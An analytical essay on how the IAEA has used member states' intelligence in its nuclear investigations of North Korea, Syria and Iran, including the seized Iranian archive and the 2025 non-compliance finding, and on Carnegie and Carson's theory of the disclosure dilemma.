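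The method relied on the decay of plutonium-241, which is present in reactor plutonium. Half of it turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount present shows how long ago the separation took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 would have decayed in a batch separated one year before the test, and about 14 per cent in a batch separated three years before. The agency's results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, although they should have matched if both came from one campaign.

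North Korea had therefore made plutonium that it had not declared, but the samples could not show how much. The IAEA said publicly that the amount could be grams or kilograms, and a bomb needs several kilograms. To find out, inspectors had to measure the rest of the waste.

US satellite photographs suggested where North Korea was keeping nuclear waste. They showed two undeclared structures near the plant at Yongbyon. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies them as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site. Inspectors who visited Building 500 in 1992 saw one storey, but photographs taken during its construction showed another below, which the builders had since covered with earth.

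On 9 February 1993 Director General Hans Blix formally asked for access to both places under the special-inspection articles of the safeguards agreement. North Korea refused on the grounds that they were military sites. Later that month the secretariat showed the American photographs to the Board in a closed session, which was a new step for the agency, and on 25 February the Board backed Blix's request. North Korea objected to the use of intelligence from a country with which it was still technically at war. On 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT.

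The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, with 13 votes in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining. Inspectors never gained access to the two sites on the agency's terms, and nearly a decade later the IAEA still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was complete.

The photographs were persuasive largely because the agency's own plutonium results already showed a discrepancy. A Board member who distrusted American intelligence still had to account for those results. On their own, pictures of a buried storey and a patch of disturbed ground would have been weak evidence of anything nuclear.

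### Syria's destroyed reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert, at a site the agency calls Dair Alzour. ElBaradei asked any government with information to share it, but the United States did not do so for nearly eight months, according to the Arms Control Association. The U.S. Department of State's *June 5, 2008 Syria Statement* (2008), delivered to the Board, says that the United States gave the secretariat its information on 24 April. According to this information, the building was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, a type suited to making plutonium for weapons, which Syria had built with North Korean help but had not yet loaded with fuel.

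By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and levelled the ground. Scoop's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Dispatches Team To Syria* (2008) reported that ElBaradei called it "deeply regrettable" that his agency had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force first. Inspectors could have entered the building while it still stood, if Syria had let them in. Israel and the United States presumably judged that Syria would refuse, or would use the warning to hide the reactor.

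Syria admitted inspectors for one day, on 23 June 2008. They took environmental samples, looked at the water pumps and asked for documents, which they never received. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2008) reported that several laboratories had found particles of chemically processed natural uranium in the samples. Syria, which had declared no such uranium at the site, suggested that the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA (2009) judged this unlikely because the particles' composition and shape did not match uranium munitions.

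The agency relied on governments for images of the site soon after the bombing, because commercial suppliers had no sharp photographs taken before 24 October 2007, when the ground had already been cleared. Two member states provided images from just after the attack that showed the inside of the building, including what looked like a reactor's radiation shield, heat-exchanger rooms and a pool for spent fuel. The agency bought a radar image from the same period as a partial check, and it matched the photographs as far as its coarser detail allowed. The agency offered to show all the images to Syria, which declined.

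The agency could test other parts of the allegation itself. Syria said that the pumps by the river supplied a civilian water-treatment plant five kilometres away. Inspectors calculated that the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor, the size alleged. Satellite images showed that the pumps were not connected to the treatment plant before the bombing. They also showed a pipe running from the destroyed building back to the river further downstream, as a reactor's cooling system would require. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of that pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant.

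The graphite particles in the samples were too small to show whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor, and the stainless steel could have had other uses. Syria refused access to three more locations that member states had linked to the project, so the agency could not give an opinion on them.

In May 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. A note in his report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), explains that absolute proof of a state's compliance or non-compliance is impossible, so the IAEA draws "reasonable" inferences from all the information available. By that standard the conclusion was sound, because the uranium, the pipes and the purchased images all supported it, and none of this evidence depended on the word of a government hostile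 to Syria.

Hibbs (2011) reported in *The IAEA and Syria* that many non-aligned governments were unconvinced, arguing that "very likely" was too weak for a finding of non-compliance. The agency's experts had told these governments that they themselves were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. Hibbs thought the deeper problem was distrust of the secretariat. Washington had urged Amano to demand a special inspection, but he did not. If Syria had refused one, the Board would have had a clearer breach to vote on, though after the North Korean case Amano had reason to doubt that a demand would produce access.

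On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011), called for access to all the sites, material and people the agency needed. Russia and China voted against it, and because both can veto Security Council action, the Council took none.

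The inspectors got their answer after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that samples the inspectors had taken earlier in 2024 contained processed uranium. On 17 July 2026 the new government disclosed a store of nuclear material to the agency, and in August it took inspectors there. Israel and the United States had been watching one undeclared site for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

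The agency found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal in Syria, most of it already made into fuel rods. It also confirmed that the former government had built a plant to make the fuel, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said the reactor had been "almost completed" but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September the Board agreed without objection that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

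These discoveries bear out the 2008 American intelligence and the agency's 2011 inference. They came 19 years after the bombing and required a change of government in Damascus.

### The "alleged studies" on Iran

The US government obtained a large set of documents on Iranian nuclear research in 2004 and showed part of it to senior IAEA officials the following year. The agency called the research the "alleged studies" because it had not established that the documents were genuine. The documents described three kinds of work: converting uranium into a compound known as green salt, testing high explosives and detonators, and redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to hold what looked like a nuclear warhead. The collection eventually ran to more than a thousand pages, many of them electronic.

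In Syria the agency could check the allegation by inspecting a site. Most of the documents about Iran concerned explosives, calculations and missile parts, which leave no uranium for inspectors to find. Iran said that the documents were forgeries, though it accepted that some names and details in them were correct. It also said that conventional explosives and missiles were outside the agency's remit. Iran complained that the agency would not give it copies of many of the documents, and ElBaradei publicly asked the governments that supplied them to relax their restrictions on sharing them.

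The secretariat looked for corroboration, and more than ten member states supplied further information on the experiments, purchases, travel and finance. Staff interviewed people from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold Iran nuclear technology. They also spoke to a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran, and compared his account with his published papers. The agency judged the information credible overall because it was technically consistent and came from many sources over several years. That is a fair reason to believe the general picture, but the states' reports are not all independent if some of those states share intelligence with one another.

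Amano published the analysis in an annex to his November 2011 report. ElBaradei had the earlier documents for years but never published so full an assessment. The annex divided the agency's concerns into 12 areas, from the purchase of equipment to preparations for a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2025). The agency believed that Iran had run an organised weapons programme, the AMAD Plan, until leaders halted it in late 2003, and that some of the work had continued. In 2007, US intelligence had also dated the halt to 2003. Hibbs called publication a calculated risk and argued that the agency's credibility in such cases rests on the Director General personally.

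On 18 November 2011 the Board expressed "deep and increasing concern" and called on Iran to give the agency access to documents, sites and people. It did not make a new finding of non-compliance. The Board had already found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 for concealing nuclear material and enrichment work, and had reported it to the Security Council in 2006.

Iran cooperated enough for a final assessment only after the nuclear deal of July 2015, which required that cooperation. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the results supported some of the allegations and weakened others. The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and had run computer models of one as late as 2009. But the agency accepted Iran's account of a uranium mine that it had suspected of supplying the programme. It also judged some of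 the evidence of work on a neutron source, the part that starts the chain reaction, to be "weaker than previously considered".

The agency suspected that explosive tests had taken place in a building at Parchin, a military site. Iran carried out extensive building work there after inspectors asked for access in 2012. Samples taken in 2015 contained processed uranium particles and did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals, but the agency could not determine what had happened in it. The Board voted unanimously that December to close the investigation. A little over two years later, Israeli agents seized a much larger collection of Iran's nuclear documents in Tehran.

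## What did the IAEA do with the seized Iranian nuclear archive?

At the end of January 2018, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and 183 CDs. Israel estimated that this was a fifth of an archive on Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the documents on television on 30 April, eight days before Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the 2015 nuclear deal. Israel was campaigning against the deal, so other governments had reason to wonder how it had chosen what to show.

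### Who read the documents

Israel gave material from the archive to the United States and the IAEA, and let small groups of outside researchers read some of it. The agency has not said publicly what it received. In March 2019 a US official confirmed that the agency was evaluating the documents, according to the Arms Control Association. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) wrote in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the agency has the archive "in its entirety", which can only mean the part that Israel took.

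A Harvard University team that included both supporters and sceptics of the 2015 deal went to Israel in January 2019 to read selected documents. In *The Iran nuclear archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2021) concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and test one underground. They also found that Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood, and that foreign scientists had helped it. Iran had obtained several foreign weapon designs.

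The team was convinced that the archive was genuine but could not test this properly. It saw mostly copies, had no authentication experts, and relied on its Israeli hosts for translations because none of its members spoke Farsi. *NTI Seminar*, Kindler's account of a talk by two team members, reports that they trusted the documents partly because the contents matched facts already known about the programme. This match is weaker support than it sounds, because a skilled forger would have matched the same facts, and much of what outsiders knew came from earlier intelligence, including the "alleged studies".

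The documents covered a period that ended in the mid-2000s. The team could not tell from them why Iran had stopped, what it had done since, or whether its intentions had changed. It also could not know what was in the four-fifths of the archive that Israel had left behind. Israeli officials were confident they had a representative sample, because many of the documents were overviews of the whole programme.

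Scott and Stewart (2019) pointed out in *Can the Iran nuclear deal survive as the IAEA investigates Israeli allegations?* that neither the NPT nor the 2015 deal banned Iran from keeping an archive of past weapons work. The IAEA's narrower concern was nuclear material. Iran had to account for all its material, however long ago it had acquired it, so any sign of undeclared uranium obliged the agency to ask where that uranium was now.

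After the failure of American intelligence on Iraq in 2003, the agency had also become more careful about whom it believed. According to Scott and Stewart, it looks for its own corroboration of one state's intelligence before asking to visit places outside declared nuclear sites. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, so inspectors could request such visits if they had grounds. Between 2019 and 2022 the agency investigated four places that Iran had not declared.

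### Turquzabad

In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and urged the IAEA to inspect it. The agency studied commercial satellite images, which showed containers coming and going from 2010. Between mid-July and mid-August 2018, after Netanyahu's broadcast but before his UN speech, someone removed items from the site. From early November the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground.

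The agency asked Iran about the site in January 2019, and Iran replied that it had no undeclared material or activity there. Inspectors took environmental samples in February, about five months after the speech. They found particles of natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin", meaning people had processed it. Their composition suggested uranium conversion, the chemical process that turns ore concentrate into the compounds used for enrichment or fuel.

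Further analysis of the same samples found particles of slightly depleted uranium, and others of low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, which forms in quantity only inside a reactor. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) noted that similar particles had turned up in Iran years earlier on imported centrifuge parts. The particles in these samples could therefore have come from contaminated second-hand equipment, so they do not prove that Iran enriched uranium in secret.

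Iranian officials first suggested that a private company had stored equipment from a uranium mine in the warehouse. Inspectors tested Iran's account of the natural uranium by sampling a uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas and a conversion plant at Isfahan, both of which Iran had declared. In November 2020 the agency reported that the account was not technically credible. Iran offered no explanation for the altered particles until 2022, when it said a third party might have contaminated the site as sabotage.

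The IAEA and Iran also disagreed about what happened to the containers. The agency concluded that they had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both, and that some had been taken away intact by lorry in 2018 to a place it could not identify. Iran replied in 2023 that workers had dismantled every container on site. It promised to say where the pieces went but had not done so by February 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

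### Varamin and Marivan

In August 2019 the agency sent Iran questions about two more places, with photographs and other supporting documents, and got no answers. It asked to visit both in January 2020, and Iran refused. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate. On 26 August, Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran agreed terms for the visits, and by the end of September, more than a year after the first questions, inspectors had taken samples at both sites.

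At Varamin, the agency suspected that Iran had run a small uranium plant between 1999 and 2003. Most of the buildings had disappeared in 2004, long before the archive surfaced, but samples from the site contained processed uranium. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt. The agency replied that neither the samples nor satellite images from 1999 to 2004 supported this, and that producing the salt would not explain the uranium.

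The agency concluded that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant for milling uranium ore and converting it to oxide. In 2022 it added that Iran had "possibly" also made, on a laboratory scale, uranium tetrafluoride and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. By February 2025 it was reporting this finding without the word "possibly".

Other details must have come from documents. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency's fuller report of May 2025 described how Iranian staff had sorted the plant's equipment by level of contamination and packed it into 13 containers, five of which they considered essential. Swabs taken 17 years later could not have revealed that. The agency judged that the containers ended up at Turquzabad and said the samples supported this. Iran objected that the link relied on a single poor-quality satellite image. Even if the agency is right about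 the containers, the isotopically altered particles at Turquzabad must have come from somewhere other than Varamin.

Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had an area with bunkers for testing explosives and a separate group of support buildings. Photographs and other information suggested that in 2003 Iran had tested shielding there for neutron detectors, which would record whether a bomb's neutron source had worked. In July 2019, just after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, satellite images showed the support buildings being demolished. Iran later said that a ministry had sold them to a private buyer, who pulled them down for scrap metal.

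Inspectors found uranium particles at Marivan too. Iran said that an organisation from another country had run a mine there until 1994, that the area was then empty, and that the bunkers had sheltered bomb-disposal crews. But satellite images showed activity after 1994, and the other country told the agency that Iran's information did not link the organisation's work to the uranium. In 2022 Iran suggested sabotage instead. In 2023 it went back to the mine explanation and gave more detail about a chemical laboratory there. The agency accepted this as a possible explanation for the particles, which were depleted uranium, and stopped treating the matter as outstanding.

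The IAEA kept its view of what Iran had done at Marivan. In May 2025, according to Albright and colleagues, it went further and said that four explosive tests there in 2003 had used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, in which charges drive a shock wave inward to compress a bomb's core. The agency believed that Iran had also planned a "cold test" of a complete device with a core of natural or depleted uranium, but it had no information on whether the test took place.

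These conclusions depend heavily on documents and photographs, because the uranium at Marivan now has a possible innocent explanation. The agency found that photographs of the bunkers matched commercial satellite images and what its inspectors saw at the site. This is good evidence that the photographs show a real place in Iran, but it doesn't establish what anyone tested there.

### Lavisan-Shian

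In the fourth case, the agency asked Iran in July 2019 about a disc of natural uranium metal, apparently drilled in 2003, and sent photographs. Iran did not reply. After further analysis, the agency placed the work at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran had razed in 2003 and 2004. The agency had visited the site in 2004, after the demolition, and saw no point in going back to take samples.

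Inspectors instead looked for the disc at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, which Iran had declared and which had once made similar discs. They checked the laboratory's stocks in September 2020 and November 2021. They could not identify the disc, but could not rule out that someone had melted it down and recast it.

In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that staff at Lavisan-Shian had drilled at least one of ten uranium discs, which weighed about 10 kilograms in all, to make metal flakes, and had chemically processed the flakes at least twice. Iran should have declared this work. The agency then said that it had no more questions, but it had not cleared Iran. It later explained that Iran was giving no information, the site was gone and too much time had passed for further efforts to succeed. In 2025 it added that the uranium had been used in neutron sources for a bomb.

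The agency's own measurements later gave the story some indirect support. In March 2022, Iran dissolved metal items and solid waste from the laboratory, containing 302.7 kilograms of uranium, at its conversion plant. The amount of uranium inspectors verified differed from the amount Iran had declared. Iran corrected its accounts for the conversion plant in 2024, but this shifted the discrepancy back to the laboratory, leaving some uranium from metal-making experiments in 1995-2000 unaccounted for. The agency said that measurement error could not explain the gap.

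Iran rejected the calculation and pointed out that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003, but the uranium could have left the laboratory before inspectors sealed what remained. The gap in the accounts could also be due to losses or bad records in the 1990s, and it does not show that a disc went to Lavisan-Shian, a claim that still depends on documents and photographs.

### Iran's objections

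Iran's longest reply was a diplomatic note of 3 June 2025, which the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran argued that the whole case came from "fabricated data" provided by Israel, a country that sabotages Iran's nuclear plants and kills its scientists. Israel's hostility is a good reason to check anything it supplies, but it has no bearing on the uranium particles that the agency itself collected at Turquzabad and Varamin. The satellite pictures of the clean-up also came from commercial sources, not from Israel.

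Israel's documents still influenced the investigation. The agency probably used them to decide where to look, although it does not say who supplied its leads. The documents also provided most of the evidence of what Iran's work was for. A uranium particle can show that someone processed uranium at a site, and sometimes how, but not whether they wanted it for a bomb. Without the documents, the agency could still have said that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material, but it could have said much less about neutron sources and implosion tests.

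The Iranian note also said that Iran had admitted inspectors to the sites voluntarily, with no duty to do so, and complained that the agency had never supplied detailed information with its questions. The agency says that it sent documents and photographs. Iran must have received at least some of the photographs, since it told inspectors in May 2022 that the pictures of Marivan were fabricated. Before the visits, Iran could argue that a rival's papers did not raise a genuine question under its safeguards agreement, although the Board disagreed in June 2020. After the laboratories found uranium, the question was based on the agency's own results.

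Iran made a better point when it accused the agency of reopening the inquiry into weapons work that the Board had closed in December 2015. The Arms Control Association describes the newer investigation as a separate matter of accounting for nuclear material, which is legally correct and fits the agency's questions about missing uranium. But the discussion of implosion tests in the May 2025 report went well beyond accounting. Iran also said that the agency had raised the neutron sources in that report without first discussing them with Iran. If so, the agency departed from its usual practice.

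Sabotage is harder to rule out by chemical analysis alone, because the analysis cannot identify who left a particle. Israeli agents had already got into a guarded warehouse in Tehran, and they could presumably have scattered uranium in an empty one. Iran said in 2022 that sabotage was possible but offered no evidence. In its 2025 note, it said that its security services had found further clues and might supply documents later. It added that cameras at Turquzabad could not have recorded the sabotage, because their owners had installed them only after the site appeared in the news.

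The theory has to explain more than the particles. People scraped the ground at Turquzabad before the inspectors arrived, and others demolished the buildings at Marivan. The containers left Turquzabad before Netanyahu named it. Iran gives ordinary explanations for these events, citing a tenant tidying up before returning the property, scrap collectors, and the normal traffic of a storage yard. But it has attributed the same uranium sometimes to sabotage and sometimes to a mine. An undeclared programme is a simpler explanation for the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin and the behaviour around them. The choice between explanations is more open at Marivan, and there are no samples to explain at Lavisan-Shian.

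### The finding of non-compliance

The Board had already passed resolutions pressing Iran in June 2020, June 2022, November 2022, June 2024 and November 2024. Thirty of its 35 members voted for the June 2022 resolution, but only 19 voted for the one in November 2024, with 12 abstaining. The Board's membership changes every year, which explains some of the decline, but the agency's samples were evidently not enough to maintain the earlier level of support.

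The November 2024 resolution asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. The assessment was the first to join the four cases. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had stored what remained of it at Turquzabad until 2018. The agency also said it had no credible indications of such a programme at present, and Iran quoted that statement in its reply.

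Albright and colleagues, who have long argued for a tougher line on Iran, pointed to another passage, in which the agency reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. The agency did not disclose how Iran got them, and Iran called the accusation slander. The Harvard team had seen signs of something similar in the archive, where papers about the IAEA had their own colour code and some suggested that, before 2003, Iran knew of inspections in advance. An inspectorate may therefore have to keep its questions secret from the state it inspects, as well as protect the sources and methods of the states that help it.

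On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) quotes the resolution, which based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. A member could support both findings without trusting everything in the archive, because the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin still had no credible explanation. Albright and colleagues had urged the Board to report Iran to the UN Security Council, but it did not do so at that meeting.

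### The attacks and the loss of access

Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iranian officials have accused the agency of providing a pretext. An air campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the vote cannot have caused the attack, but it did help Israel justify it. Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

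The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. It estimated that, on the day the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified almost all of it shortly before the attacks but have not been able to verify it since.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. When the Board passed another resolution on 20 November asking for regular reports on the uranium stock, Iran the same day declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied that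 Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it.

The agency now had to watch from a distance, and that month it saw regular traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. Inspectors asked to go in, but Iran did not let them. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, during indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators, and the agency halted its work in Iran once more. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 1-3 June but nowhere else.

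Iran's stated reasons for keeping inspectors out apply better to damaged sites than to undamaged ones. In August 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that inspectors could not enter damaged facilities until the two sides had a protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Unexploded bombs and the threat of more attacks are real obstacles. But ten declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not touch, apart from the three units at Bushehr, were also closed to inspectors in the months before the agency's June 2026 report.

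Little had changed by November, when the agency told member states that it did not know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the Board that the agency had again inspected only Bushehr in the past quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented access. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim of aggression, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

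AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reported that in early November the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel. A report that Iran cited this reward when it refused inspectors remains unconfirmed, but Araghchi wrote to Grossi and the UN on 10 November to ask them to condemn the offer. He warned that it could endanger nuclear workers and erode confidence in safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026). By then Iran had already been keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites for well over a year, so the reward can at most have given it another argument for doing so.

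The offer also suggests that access to evidence becomes less equal when inspectors leave. Until June 2025, every member of the Board could read the agency's figures for Iran's enriched uranium. Now the governments that know most about the uranium are those with satellites, agents and money for informants, notably the United States and Israel, which bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

### Iran's claim to hold Israeli files

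On 7 June 2025, five days before the Board's vote, Iranian state television reported that Iran's intelligence services had obtained thousands of secret Israeli documents, many on nuclear facilities. The intelligence minister promised to publish them. Grossi said the agency had received no official communication about the files, which seemed to concern Soreq, a research centre south of Tel Aviv that IAEA inspectors already visit. Iranian television later broadcast pictures it said came from the files.

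Israel also announced its seizure of the archive on television, but it then let outside researchers read selected documents and gave the IAEA material to check. There is no public sign that Iran has done either, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the files it announced are genuine or important. Iran could still give them to the IAEA.

The agency could do much less with them, however. Israel never joined the NPT, so it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement like Iran's. Its agreement with the agency applies only to specified items, including the small American-supplied reactor at Soreq. The agreement does not cover the reactor at Dimona, where Israel is widely believed to have made plutonium for its nuclear weapons.

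Iran's note complained that the agency lacked the courage to act against Israel. Courage would make no difference, because Israel has no obligation to declare Dimona and so does not violate its safeguards agreement by omitting it. Genuine plans for the reactor might embarrass Israel, but inspectors would have no declaration to compare them with and no right to visit the building.

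## Who shares intelligence with an inspectorate, about whom, and how far can it be trusted?

Israel gave the IAEA documents about the nuclear programme of Iran, its main enemy. Iran claims to hold Israeli files but, as far as outsiders can tell, has not shared them with the agency. No rule required either government to hand anything over, so the agency learns what its members choose to tell it, and they often have good reasons to withhold information.

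### The disclosure dilemma

Suppose an intelligence agency photographs a hidden nuclear plant. Publishing the picture will put pressure on the country that built the plant, but it will also show that country, and any other with something to hide, what the satellite can see. They may then put the next plant underground. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. They call the political gain from exposing a violator an "incrimination benefit", and the harm a government suffers when others change their behaviour an "adaptation cost". A government faces the dilemma only if it expects both. It has little to lose if the target already knows about the satellite, and little to gain if the violator is a friend.

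Disclosing intelligence can do serious harm. According to Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, Serb forces returned to mass graves and scattered the evidence after Germany released drone photographs of the sites during the war in Bosnia. The Kennedy administration won wide support when it published pictures of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but Carnegie and Carson quote a March 1963 memorandum in which the director of central intelligence said that these disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

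A government can try to protect its sources and methods by publishing its conclusion without the details, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. This often fails, because inspectors need the details to follow up the claim. Without them, other governments may also suspect manipulation, since they know the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. NATO governments hesitated over the American charge about the 9M729 missile for similar reasons. Showing the raw intelligence only to close allies is safer, but it may not win enough votes. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with its intelligence on a suspected nuclear programme but still need the support of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

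A government can also share sensitive intelligence with an inspectorate that can keep secrets. The inspectorate restricts who can read the material, has its own experts test it, and reports its conclusions to all members. The government has to trust the inspectorate to protect the material, and the other members have to trust that its experts are competent and impartial. The protection does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The protection was still useful because it kept almost everyone else out.

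The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is one of their main examples. The United States had helped set up and pay for the court, but at first refused to give it intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The tribunal then adopted rules to protect such material, including more closed hearings, and American officials handed over evidence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. The rules probably helped, but the indictment came in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and by then American officials were also much keener to see Milošević accused.

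### Does better secrecy bring in more intelligence?

The best evidence concerns the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled new data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the agency and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. A chapter of their later book, *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), uses the same approach. They compared the years before and after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence in the early 1990s. Afterwards, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

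Better secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the increase in sharing than for the fall in suspected facilities, but much else changed at the same time. The Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the Soviet Union collapsed, and the secretariat began asking for intelligence it had previously done little with. The book's index lists the Cold War as an alternative explanation that Carnegie and Carson consider. They also argue that the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms politically possible, so the effects of the reforms are hard to separate from those of the Cold War's end in a before-and-after comparison.

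The number of suspected facilities could have fallen without any help from intelligence. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, and in 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants, largely because their governments had changed and relations between them had improved. Any count of secret tips also includes only those that somebody later revealed. After 1991 the agency spoke more openly about using intelligence, so some of the increase in recorded tips may be due to outsiders hearing about more of them.

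Donors still have reason to worry about leaks. A proposal for an IAEA intelligence unit, published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, predicted that some intelligence officials would object that sharing more with the agency would endanger sources and methods. The agency's statement in 2025 that Iran had obtained some of its confidential papers must have added to this concern. But governments also leak when it suits them. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield, which it said came from officials of a country critical of Iran. Hibbs thought that the IAEA had probably seen the document already and was still debating whether it was genuine.

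States could avoid the problem by letting an inspectorate collect secret intelligence itself, but they almost never do. Carnegie and Carson attribute this partly to cost and partly to states' fear that the inspectorate would one day use the same powers against them. Almost half of the international organisations in their data have a system for protecting confidential information, yet nearly all the sensitive material still comes from governments.

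### Rivals and allies

Better protection makes it easier for a government to share intelligence, but gives it no reason to expose its allies. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other state. As a result, the agency has scrutinised countries outside the American alliance system, such as Iran, more closely than American allies such as Pakistan, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book in Ethics & International Affairs.

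The comparison probably overstates the effect. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so inspectors could have done little with a tip about its weapons plants. Taiwan is a better example because its nuclear plants were under IAEA safeguards. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA defected to the United States. Washington then pressed Taiwan, mostly in private, to shut a research reactor suited to making plutonium for weapons. This ended the danger, probably faster than a debate at the IAEA's Board would have, but it left other governments with little evidence on whether Taiwan had kept its promises.

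A government may stay silent about a violation for reasons other than friendship with the violator. In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help to rally other countries against the programme, but they did not publicise what they had found. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing a violation can damage the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and the violator's neighbours feel more threatened. A government that wants to preserve the rules may therefore expose some violations and conceal others. An outsider who notices the silence usually cannot tell which motive explains it.

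Governments outside the West can also supply tips. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the report, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. Moscow had good reason to report the preparations, because South Africa was an embarrassment to the West.

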